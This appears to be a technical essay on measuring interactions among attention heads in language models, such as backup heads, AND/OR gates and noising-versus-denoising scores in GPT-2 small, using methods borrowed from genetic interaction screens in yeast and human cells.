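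Patching many components at once can also show what a gradient method may have missed. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion neuron activations, too many to patch individually. Kramár and colleagues propose using gradients to pick out the top components and then patching random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they test the hypothesis that its effect is at least θ. If they can reject this hypothesis for every component, the search has probably missed nothing larger than θ. For average effects over many prompts, this takes far fewer runs than patching even the top thousand components on every prompt. But the method assumes that effects add up, so it could miss a component whose interactions with others hide its effect.

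GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so patching each one separately is practical. This single-head screen gives exact scores for the prompts used, and pooling should not replace it. A second, pooled screen would be worth adding to measure the effect of each head when a few others are missing.

A short pilot could find the largest fraction of heads one can ablate while the model still reliably prefers the right name. If that fraction were 5%, the main experiment might use 20,000 new prompts, each run once intact and once with about seven random heads ablated, for 40,000 runs in total. If the regression's residuals for the change in logit difference had a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the standard error of each head's effect would be about 0.016. A head whose pooled effect differs from its single-head score by much more than this standard error probably interacts with other heads.

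## How interactions distort one-at-a-time scores

A single-head screen measures each head while all the others work normally. If heads compensate for one another or depend on one another, ranking them by score can mislead even when every score is exact. Geneticists have studied the same problem, and say that two genes interact if disabling both has an effect that one would not predict from disabling each alone.

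### An interaction depends on the scale

Predicting the joint effect of two perturbations requires a rule for combining their separate effects. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* calls this rule the neutrality function and recommends choosing one under which most pairs of genes do not interact.

Suppose yeast cells grow at 0.8 of the normal rate without gene A and at 0.7 without gene B. If each loss removes a fixed share of growth, the double mutant should grow at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If each loss removes a fixed amount, it should grow at 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.50. A measured rate of 0.53 would be lower than expected under the first rule and higher than expected under the second.

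*The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* reports that the multiplicative rule, which becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, predicts yeast growth adequately. The choice of rule does not always matter. *Genetic landscape of T cells identifies synthetic lethality for T-ALL* compares four rules and finds no material difference in the results. The choice should matter most when interactions are small compared with the perturbations' separate effects.

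Circuit researchers make the same choice when they pick an output measure. If only the two names in an IOI sentence are possible, the probability of "Mary" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the logit difference. Suppose d is 3.56, ablating either of two heads lowers it by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 2. The heads don't interact on the logit scale. But the probability falls from 97.2% to 92.8% with one head ablated and to 82.6% with both. Each ablation alone lowers it by 4.4 percentage points, and the two together lower it by 14.6. That is 5.8 points more than the sum of the separate effects, which looks like an interaction.

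The logit difference is usually the better scale for a circuit. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, and apart from a normalisation step, the logits are a linear function of the final stream. Two heads that affect the logits only directly should therefore have nearly additive effects. An interaction on this scale suggests that one head changes what the other does, or that some later component responds to both.

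### Backup pairs and AND pairs

For heads, it is convenient to measure an effect as a cost, meaning the fall in the logit difference. The interaction between heads A and B is then

I(A, B) = cost(A and B) − cost(A) − cost(B).

Geneticists usually measure fitness instead of damage, so their interactions have the opposite sign. A double mutant that is sicker than expected has a negative genetic interaction, but the interaction is positive when measured as damage.

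In an invented example, ablating head A lowers performance by 0.2, ablating head B by 0.1, and ablating both by 2.0. The interaction is 1.7. A screen that keeps only heads whose ablation lowers performance by more than 0.3 would discard both, although the model needs at least one of them. A sequential search such as ACDC would discard whichever it tested first. Ablating the other would then lower performance by a further 1.8 or 1.9, so the search would keep it, and the circuit would contain a different head depending on the order of the search.

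In the opposite case, a later component works only if it receives the right signal from both heads. Ablating either head alone lowers performance by 2.0, and ablating both lowers it by the same amount, so the interaction is −2.0. The single-head scores add up to 4.0, twice the actual drop from ablating both.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder backup effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a year with a later one. Ablating MLP layer 1 reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, a positive interaction of 0.216. An earlier study had described the first few MLP layers mainly as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it. Ablating one layer in a chain removes part of the input to later ones, so every pair should have a negative interaction. Four of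 the six pairs did, but layer 2 had positive interactions with layers 1 and 3, so its function seems to overlap with theirs.

### Duplicate genes and backup heads

In the extreme genetic case, cells survive the loss of either of two genes but die if they lose both. *Genetic interaction networks* calls this a synthetic lethal interaction. It can arise when a gene has been duplicated and the two copies still do the same job. Each copy then compensates for the loss of the other, so a one-gene screen misses both.

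Genetic compensation is a different process, in which a cell responds to losing one gene by raising the expression of another. A Perturb-seq profile can help tell the two apart, because it shows whether the second gene's RNA has increased. The equivalent check in a network is to record the outputs of the other heads after ablating one.

When a researcher ablates a head, the network's weights stay the same, but later components read a different residual stream, and their outputs may partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens by comparing each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the fall in that logit after ablation. If a head contributes 1.0 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.4 (invented numbers), later components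 have made up the other 0.6. On the tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, many heads in later layers showed incomplete self-repair.

On IOI, *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that after the three Name Mover Heads are ablated, self-repair raises the score of the correct name, "Mary", in two ways. Backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it themselves. Negative heads such as 10.7 attend less to "Mary", so they lower its score less.

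Some of the published backup heads may not be backups in this sense. Wang and colleagues picked eight heads that had a large enough direct effect after the Name Movers were knocked out. A head can pass that test even if its effect didn't grow when the Name Movers were removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measured how much each of the eight contributed to the right answer by ablating it with and without the Name Movers in place. Removing the Name Movers raised the contribution of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of head 11.2 from −0.36 to 0.24. But three of the four heads that behave most like Name Movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) contributed about the same amount either way.

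The architecture partly explains this for head 9.0. Two of the Name Movers are in its own layer and the third is in the next one, so ablating them cannot change its output. The other two heads could have changed their outputs in response, but they seem mostly to add to the Name Movers' effect. The two studies also used different replacement values, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Noising and denoising measure different effects

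Noising puts a component's corrupted activation into a clean run, and denoising does the reverse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes, to work out what each one measures. They compare four runs for a component M, with clean prompt a and corrupted prompt a′:

- Y(a) is the output on the clean prompt.
- Y(a′) is the output on the corrupted prompt.
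- Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean prompt with M's corrupted activation.
- Y(a′, M(a)) is the output on the corrupted prompt with M's clean activation.

Noising gives the natural indirect effect, and denoising gives the pure indirect effect:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)),

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

The difference between them is an interaction term:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′).

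This has the same form as an interaction between two genes, except that the second "gene" is everything that bypasses M. For an attention head, that is the residual stream entering its layer and the other heads in the layer. The pure effect is the head's effect when the rest of the network has the corrupted input, so despite its name, it is not the head's true importance. The natural effect is the head's effect when the rest of the network has the clean input.

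The difference is large on IOI. The table gives average effects over 1,000 prompt pairs whose corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names. Ranks are among all 144 heads.

| Head | Published role | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
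| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | Negative | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Noising scores understate the importance of the heads that copy the name. Ablating head 9.6 even improves the model's performance, so ranking heads by these scores would put it almost last.

Denoising misses most of the earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The corrupted sentence usually contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring the signal that a name is repeated does little because the Name Movers have no "Mary" to copy. Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads among the top 26 heads, while denoising ranks only one of them there.

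A search that uses only one direction will therefore miss part of the mechanism, even with unlimited data. For a screen of 144 heads, running both directions takes 290 forward passes per prompt pair, about twice as many as noising alone. Calculating the interaction term then requires no additional passes.

### Why the prompts affect the size of the interaction

To see where the interaction comes from, let s be the fraction of the way M's activation has moved from its corrupted value to its clean one, let t be the same fraction for the rest of the network, and let g(s, t) be the output. Noising measures g(1, 1) − g(0, 1), and denoising measures g(1, 0) − g(0, 0). The two are equal if the effect of moving M does not depend on t.

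Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the difference as

INT = δₘᵀ H̄ δ_b,

where δₘ is the change in M's output between the two prompts, δ_b is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output. These derivatives measure how sharply the output curves. This gives a limit on the interaction's size:

|INT| ≤ ‖δₘ‖ × ‖δ_b‖ × the greatest curvature.

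The interaction would be zero if the later layers were linear. It is also zero if changing the prompt does not affect M, or does not affect what bypasses M. The bound explains why similar prompts tend to give small interactions, but dissimilar prompts need not give large ones.

The experiments broadly fit this account. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. The correlation with unrelated names was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and the correlation on the year task was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

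Choosing more similar prompts as a remedy also changes what the experiment can detect. When the names are swapped, the second mention still repeats an earlier name, so the heads that detect repetition produce much the same signal. Noising then ranks all four Induction Heads outside the top 26, whereas with three unrelated names it ranks one of them, head 5.5, second.

Compiled models can make interactions seem rarer than they are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 programs that Tracr had compiled into transformers. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so there are few places where two signals can affect each other. A search method can therefore recover these circuits perfectly and still be unable to handle a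 backup head, which matters when researchers use compiled models to validate such methods.

### Interactions among sets of heads

The cost of ablating a set of heads C is the sum of the separate costs plus every interaction within the set:

cost(C) = Σ cost(M) + Σ I(T).

The first sum runs over the heads in C, and the second over every subset T with at least two heads. For three heads there are three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction, which is

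I(A, B, C) = cost(ABC) − cost(AB) − cost(AC) − cost(BC) + cost(A) + cost(B) + cost(C).

For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the full expansion has about 67 million terms. A single-head screen measures 26 of them.

These interactions explain why ablating every head can reduce the logit difference less than ablating only the circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the circuit's 26 heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Ablating only the circuit also caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs. Shi and colleagues had seen something similar when they removed the circuit's edges.

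The effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. With the circuit intact, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. With the circuit gone, ablating them raises it by 1.08, so they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. Ablating both groups together therefore does about 2.52 less damage than the sum of ablating each alone, an interaction of −2.52. Removing a circuit can also do more damage than removing every head, so its damage can't be treated as a share of that total.

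Within the circuit, the interactions are large but partly cancel out. The performance drops from knocking out each of the 26 heads alone add up to 5.66, not far from the drop of 4.75 from knocking them all out together. But the S-Inhibition Heads have negative interactions with all nine of the heads that detect repetition, and these 36 interactions add up to −3.49. These heads work in series, so knocking out one leaves the other with less to contribute. The S-Inhibition Heads also have positive interactions with both negative heads, and these eight interactions add up to 2.62.

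The positive interactions here arise because negative heads do less harm when an S-Inhibition Head is missing, not because the heads back each other up. For example, ablating head 8.6 reduces the harm done by head 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62. A positive interaction can therefore mean that two heads substitute for each other, or that one makes the other harmful.

A test that looks only at the total could miss most of this. Kendiukhov, in the evaluation of single-cell models, proposed such a test to check whether single-component scores can be trusted. It computes the gap R between the total effect and the sum of the single-component effects, then subtracts a margin for sampling error:

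A = max(0, |R| − 1.96 × SE(R)),

where SE(R) is the standard error of the gap. A positive value of A is evidence that the effects don't simply add up. It was positive in 10 of 16 comparisons of model runs across three tissues, and its median was 72.5% of the total effect. These are large violations, but 16 comparisons are too few to show how common they are in general. A value of zero is not reassuring either, since positive and negative interactions may have cancelled out. The test is cheap, though, and it would be easy to report one such number with every circuit.

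### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between noising and denoising to classify edges. It describes a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their separate contributions.

They built a toy network for each gate. Two heads each output 1, and a later component receives their sum x. For the AND gate, the component outputs max(0, x − 1), which is 1 if both heads work and 0 otherwise. For the OR gate, it outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is 1 if at least one head works.

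As Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out, noising one input at a time misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates. In the toy networks, EAP with noising gives both edges of the OR gate a score of zero because the OR function is flat at x = 2, whereas ACDC discards the first edge it tests and keeps the second. With denoising, EAP misses both edges of the AND gate and ACDC again keeps only one. Noising and denoising each find every input to an ADDER gate.

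Chen and colleagues therefore search with both noising and denoising and compare the resulting circuits. They label edges that only noising finds as AND edges, edges that only denoising finds as OR edges, and edges that both find as ADDER edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the OR edges into a component mostly came from heads with the same published role. For instance, several Induction Heads fed the same S-Inhibition Head. AND edges mostly came from heads with different roles.

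Combining the two directions also made the search more stable. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, runs with different random seeds differed by about 22 fewer edges on average with ACDC and 90 fewer with Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, as expected if the combined circuit contained more of the backups. But the combined circuits were not significantly more faithful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. Faithfulness is a poor test of this method, however, because a circuit needs only one input to each OR gate to reproduce the model's output.

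The gate labels are best treated as hypotheses for further tests, because they depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, ordinary ADDER edges will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about equal in size, which seems reasonable but does not guarantee correct labels. Real interactions can also be any size, and some relationships, such as that between the S-Inhibition Heads and the negative heads, are not really gates.

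### Three-way ablations in Geneformer

Pairwise tests can miss effects that appear only when three components fail together. In the study that traced every active feature in one layer of Geneformer, Kendiukhov also tested eight sets of three features. Seven sets came from a single biological pathway each, such as cell division, and one mixed two pathways. Each set had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. The experiment ablated every combination in 200 cells and measured the effects on features in layer 17, then computed the ratio

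R = |effect of ABC| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|).

R, the joint effect divided by the sum of the separate effects, is 1 if the effects add up. It averaged 0.59 for the single-pathway sets and about 0.74 for pairs. If three features each had a separate effect of 1, these ratios would mean a joint effect of about 1.48 for two of them and 1.77 for all three. Among 5,000 measured effects on individual target features, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% and larger in 0.14%.

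The data do not establish Kendiukhov's conclusions that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates requiring several features at once. If a target needs all three features, ablating any one of them does as much damage as ablating all three, which gives a ratio of 1/3. AND gates should therefore produce ratios below 1. A chain should too, and the three features in each set lie in successive parts of the network. True backups would have small separate effects and a large joint one, which gives a ratio above 1.

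The mixed-pathway set is another reason to doubt that the low ratios came from redundancy within a pathway. If they did, its ratio should have been closer to 1, but it was 0.56, the second lowest of the eight. One set is weak evidence, and eight sets in one model cannot show how interactions work in transformers generally. The experiment does show that the separate effects of these features greatly overstate their joint effect, and that backup is rare among them.

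### What Shapley values fix and what they hide

A Shapley value avoids having to choose between an intact network and a corrupted one, because its average over all orders of adding the components covers both situations and everything in between. It can also be written in terms of interactions:

φᵢ = cost(i) + Σ I(S)/|S|,

where the sum runs over every set S that contains component i and at least one other, and |S| is the number of components in S. Each interaction is thus shared equally among its members, and the values add up to the total effect.

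For the invented backup pair, with an interaction of 1.7, the Shapley values are 0.2 + 0.85 = 1.05 and 0.1 + 0.85 = 0.95, so neither head looks unimportant any longer. For the AND pair, each value is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, so adding them no longer counts the total twice.

In Kendiukhov's synthetic test, Shapley values had a correlation of 0.789 with the true ranking of interactions, compared with 0.412 for single-component scores. But the synthetic data had the study's theoretical assumptions built in, as Kendiukhov points out, so the test mainly shows that the theory is consistent.

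Exact Shapley values are practical only for small sets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them to divide one head's importance among its query, key and value inputs, which takes only eight combinations. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a pairwise approximation for the 704 heads of TinyLlama, but this cannot fully account for interactions among three or more heads.

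Even exact values hide the mechanism. The table below adds a third invented pair, in which each head independently contributes 1.0.

| | Backup pair | AND pair | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ablating A alone | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cost of ablating B alone | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cost of ablating both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Interaction | 1.7 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
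| Shapley value of B | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unique, redundant and synergistic parts of A | 0.2, 1.7, 0 | 0, 0, 2.0 | 1.0, 0, 0 |

The Shapley values are nearly the same in all three cases, although ablating one head has very different effects. Disabling the behaviour requires removing both backup heads, but only one head of the AND pair.

The last row uses a method from *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026). The method compares a head's contribution on its own with its contribution alongside every combination of the other heads. The smallest of these contributions is the unique part. The redundant part is the head's contribution on its own minus the smallest, and the synergistic part is the largest minus its contribution on its own.

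Aghilar and colleagues argue that no single score per pair can capture how inputs interact. Their example is a rule that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. Knowing one or two inputs doesn't help predict the output, so all the information is in the three-way interaction. Some standard pairwise scores are zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs, giving each an interaction of size 1/4. The example is extreme, but it shows that even a complete map of pairwise interactions could miss a mechanism or misrepresent it.

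In a test of the method on ten heads from the IOI circuit, head 9.6 had a negative unique part, meaning it harms the prediction in at least one context. This fits the noising result, in which ablating the head improved the model's performance.

A more targeted remedy is to prevent compensation during the experiment. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patch a group of heads while holding some later components at their clean values, and average over many choices of which components to hold. When no later components are held, ablating the backup Name Movers lowers performance by 0.74 and ablating the primary ones lowers it by only 0.14. When some are held, the order reverses, with drops of 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primary heads. The second pair of numbers better reflects how much each group normally contributes, while the first better predicts what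 would happen if the group failed, because later heads can compensate in the real model.

Separating a head's contribution into unique, redundant and synergistic parts takes many more runs than estimating its Shapley value from a few random orders. The head's smallest and largest contributions may occur in rare combinations, and a search that misses the smallest will overestimate the unique part. Aghilar and colleagues could test every combination of their ten heads because there are only 1,024, but each additional head doubles the number.

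## Finding interactions without testing every pair

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Measuring every pair on 1,000 IOI prompts would take about 10.3 million patched runs, which is practical for a model this small. Measuring every triple would take another 487 million. The model's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, which would take 528 billion runs on the same prompts. Testing every pair is harder in larger models such as Llama-3.1-8B, whose 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs.

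Geneticists have the same problem. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which form about 18 million pairs, and a human cell transcribes about 10,000 genes, which form about 50 million pairs.

### A map of nearly every pair in yeast

Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) tested most pairs of yeast genes in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They used an automated procedure to cross strains carrying single mutations, and measured how well each double mutant grew by the size of its colony. Yeast needs about 1,000 of its genes to survive, so for these they used mutations that only partly disable the gene. In more than 23 million double mutants, they found about 550,000 interactions that made growth worse than expected and 350,000 that made it better, or roughly one interaction for every 25 double mutants.

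A gene's interaction profile is the list of its interactions with all other genes. Costanzo and colleagues grouped genes by how well their profiles correlated. Clusters with correlations above 0.4 mostly matched protein complexes and pathways. Looser clusters matched broader processes such as DNA repair, and the loosest matched compartments of the cell. One essential gene with no known function had a profile like those of genes that process the ends of RNA molecules, and follow-up experiments found the defect that this similarity predicted.

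All this came from measuring only growth. Similarly, a table of how pairs of heads interact in their effect on the logit difference might group heads by function, even though single-head scores on the same measure cannot.

The yeast map also shows that testing only pairs within known modules would have been very efficient but would have missed many interactions. Among pairs of essential genes in the same protein complex, 63% had double mutants that grew worse than expected, about 15 times the background rate. But many interactions linked genes that did not share even a compartment-level cluster. These made up 44% of the interactions between essential genes and 57% of those between nonessential genes in which the double mutant grew worse than expected, and about three-quarters of all interactions in which it grew better.

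Interactions between modules are fairly consistent. When two protein complexes interact, most of the interactions between their members tend to have the same sign. For any two modules, one could therefore test a few pairs of members, one from each module, and test more only if an interaction appears. Testing each module as a whole also adds statistical power, which is why Yao and colleagues grouped genes in their compressed screen.

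For attention heads, the version that takes the least compute is a group test. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest ablating a set of heads that seem to do the same job and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of ablating each head separately. If the two differ, some of the heads interact, but the test doesn't identify which ones. If they match, the interactions may only be cancelling out, as in Kendiukhov's similar test. Cancellation is less likely when the interactions have the same sign, as those between yeast complexes often do, but a researcher who doesn't yet know the modules may well group heads whose interactions have opposite signs.

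### From pairs to triples

Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, used the map of pairs to plan a search for three-way interactions. There are about 36 billion triples in yeast, so they sampled. They built 182 strains that each lacked two working genes, chosen mainly to cover a range of properties on the pairwise map, and crossed them with 1,182 single mutants representing about a fifth of the genome. If fᵢ, fᵢⱼ and fᵢⱼₖ are the fitness of a single, double and triple mutant, and εᵢⱼ = fᵢⱼ − fᵢfⱼ is a pairwise interaction, their three-way score is

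τᵢⱼₖ = fᵢⱼₖ − fᵢfⱼfₖ − εᵢⱼfₖ − εᵢₖfⱼ − εⱼₖfᵢ.

Of 195,666 triple mutants, 3,196 (1.6%) grew worse than predicted from the single and pairwise effects, compared with 2.3% of pairs in the same experiment. Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that the screen missed about 40% of real interactions and that about 20% of those it reported were false. The score mixes scales because it multiplies fitness values and then subtracts the products. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* calls such a score chimeric and compares it with a purely multiplicative one on the same data. The number of three-way interactions can depend on the scale, as it can for pairs.

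The number of three-way interactions correlated most strongly with the similarity of the first two genes' interaction profiles (0.41), and less strongly with whether those two genes interacted directly (0.23). About a third of the three-way interactions involved no pairwise interaction, so a search that only extended known interacting pairs would have missed them. Kuzmin and colleagues extrapolate that the whole genome has about 100 times as many three-way interactions as pairwise ones, although the three-way interactions are about 25% weaker.

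Costanzo and colleagues expect that some genes will show interactions only in triple mutants. Suppose genes A₁ and A₂ are duplicates, and the cell needs either their shared function or gene B. Deleting A₁ and B leaves A₂ to perform the shared function, so the double mutant looks healthy. The interaction appears only when all three genes are deleted. Groups of attention heads that do the same job pose the same problem.

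### Starting from single hits

In human cells, researchers usually screen genes singly and then test pairs of hits. *Exploring genetic interaction manifolds constructed from rich single-cell phenotypes* (Norman, Horlbeck and colleagues, 2019) started with 112 genes whose activation by CRISPRa sped up or slowed the growth of K562 cells. These genes form only 6,216 pairs. With two guides per gene plus controls, the library had 28,680 pairs of guides, and the team measured how common each pair was after ten days of growth. The pairwise scores correlated at 0.80 between replicates.

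This shortcut works because genes with larger individual effects also tend to have more interactions, as Costanzo and colleagues found in yeast. But a search restricted to hits misses interactions involving genes that have no visible effect by themselves. The yeast map contains about 10,000 pairs in which the cell survives the loss of either gene but dies if it loses both, and the search would miss any of these pairs in which one gene isn't a hit.

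Testing each hit against every other head is safer than testing hits only against each other. If a screen of 144 heads produced 26 hits, there would be 325 pairs of hits and 3,393 pairs containing at least one hit, which is about a third of all pairs. Testing the larger set would find a backup head that isn't itself a hit, as long as the head it backs up is one. It would miss two heads that compensate for each other's loss so well that neither is a hit.

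Norman and colleagues then used Perturb-seq to examine 132 of the pairs. For genes a and b, they modelled the change in the expression profile after activating both as

δₐᵦ = c₁δₐ + c₂δᵦ + error,

where δₐ and δᵦ are the changes after activating each gene alone. If the effects simply add up, both coefficients are 1. On average the model explained 71% of the variance. It also separated pairs that looked identical in the growth screen. *KLF1* with *CEBPA* and *PTPN12* with *SNAI1* had the same interaction score, 10.1. In the first pair the coefficients were 0.19 and 0.72, so the effect of *CEBPA* largely masked that of *KLF1*. In the second they were 0.60 and 0.57, so each gene weakened the other's effect. The same regression could be run on heads, with the changes in all the other heads' outputs in place of the expression profile.

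The profiles also help predict untested pairs. Norman and colleagues hid 90% of the growth interactions and predicted them from the remaining 10% with a recommender system, the type of algorithm shops use to predict customers' next purchases. The system assumed that genes with similar Perturb-seq profiles have similar interactions. The predicted and true scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5. This is too weak to rely on for a single pair, but the predictions preserved the large blocks of the map well enough to show which groups of pairs to test. For the heads of GPT-2 small, 10% would be about 1,030 pairs, and the single-head ablations would supply the profiles.

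### Choosing the next experiment from the last one

The 10% that Norman and colleagues used was a random sample. An adaptive search instead uses the results so far to decide what to test next. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) describes AssayLoop, an adaptive search for CRISPR screens that picks 100 genes in each of ten rounds. In the first three rounds, a large language model chooses genes from a description of the experiment. In the other seven, a smaller transformer, trained on 1,349 completed screens, uses the hits and misses so far to rank the remaining genes.

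Edwards and colleagues tested AssayLoop by replaying 20 later screens whose results were already known. After testing about 5% of the genes, it had found 27.7% of the hits, 5.67 times as many as random selection. Some of this gain comes from general knowledge about genes rather than from adapting to earlier results. In one example, the transformer found 11 hits in the fourth round, and would have found 7 without the earlier results.

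AssayLoop chooses single genes and would have to be extended to choose pairs. Circuit research also lacks a large archive of past pairwise screens for such a system to learn from. A simpler method that needs no archive is to measure a random tenth of the pairs and fit the recommender system to the results. The next batch could then consist mostly of pairs with large predicted interactions, plus some random pairs in case the predictions miss others, before the system is refit. Each round takes minutes in a network, compared with weeks in cells.

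### Reading interactions from random masks

Another approach is to mask many components at once, as pooled designs do, and work out the interactions from the outputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this with a Fourier transform. Let f(S) be the output when the experimenter masks the set S of components. With n components, every set T has a coefficient

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S),

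where the sum runs over all possible sets S, and |S ∩ T| is the number of components that S and T share.

If f measures how much ablation worsens performance, the coefficient for the invented backup pair from earlier is (0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 2.0)/4 = 0.425, a quarter of the pair's interaction of 1.7. In a larger network, a pair's coefficient is a quarter of its average interaction over every way of masking the other components.

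Computing all the coefficients directly would take 2ⁿ runs. SPEX avoids this by assuming that nearly all of them are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small sets (low degree). It then works as follows:

1. Draw eight random groups of components. Run the model once for each of the 256 ways of choosing some of the groups, masking every component that is in an odd number of the chosen groups.
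2. Apply a small Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. This gives 256 sums, each of which adds together the coefficients of many different sets. Since large coefficients are rare, many of the sums contain only one.
3. Find out which set that coefficient belongs to. Repeat the 256 runs, but switch the components of some fixed set P from masked to unmasked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its set shares an odd number of components with P. The pattern of signs over several choices of P identifies the set. SPEX takes these choices from an error-correcting code, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
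4. Do all this for three independent draws of the groups. Whenever one draw reveals a coefficient, subtract it from the sums in the others. Some sums that contained two large coefficients then contain only one, and the search continues until it finds nothing new.

SPEX needs about 3 × 256 × t × log₂ n runs for n components, where t is the largest number of components expected to interact. Kang and colleagues set t to 5. For 1,000 components, this comes to about 38,000 runs, compared with 499,500 to test every pair. For the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, it comes to about 28,000 runs per prompt, nearly three times the number of pairs. SPEX would still take far fewer runs than testing every larger interaction, since there are nearly 500 million sets of up to five heads.

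*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up method that needs about a tenth as many runs. It builds on the finding that large coefficients come in hierarchies. If a set of words had a large coefficient, on average more than 80% of the sets formed by leaving out one word did too. ProxySPEX therefore masks components at random and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The Fourier coefficients can be computed exactly from the fitted trees, and about 200 of them were enough for good predictions.

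A decision tree finds an interaction by splitting the runs on one component and then splitting a branch on another. This works if the first split improves the predictions. No first split helps when an output depends only on whether an odd number of components is missing, and the trees did poorly in simulations with non-hierarchical interactions of this kind.

A backup pair is easier to find. In the example, A and B have individual coefficients of −0.525 and −0.475, because random masks often remove one head when the other is already missing. Random masking therefore reveals the pair that a single-head screen would discard.

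Most of the evidence for both methods comes from masking a model's inputs:

| Experiment | What it masked | Output it measured |
|---|---|---|
| SPEX | Words, sentences or image patches in the input | The score of a class or of the original answer |
| ProxySPEX, main tests | Words, sentences or image patches in the input | The same, or how well an image matched its caption |
| ProxySPEX, training data | Images in the training set of a classifier | The retrained classifier's margin for the right class |
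| ProxySPEX, attention heads | Heads in three adjacent layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Accuracy on history questions |

In the input experiments, SPEX predicted outputs under new masks up to 20% better than methods that assume additive effects. In a film review containing "never fails to impress", additive methods scored "never" and "fails" separately, but SPEX found that they act together.

The experiment on attention heads is the most relevant to circuits. Butler and colleagues took 96 heads at a time, set random subsets of them to zero and scaled up the remaining outputs in each layer to compensate. They measured accuracy on 120 questions for each of 5,000 subsets, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep, and on 111 other questions the pruned models were more accurate than those chosen by an additive LASSO or by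 taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

The 96 heads form 4,560 pairs, so 5,000 runs could have tested every pair. But removing two heads would probably change few of the 120 answers, so accuracy would barely change. Pooling makes sense with such a coarse measure. The pruning results show that the interactions are useful as a group, but Butler and colleagues did not confirm individual interactions by ablating particular pairs.

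### Looking for the backup Name Movers

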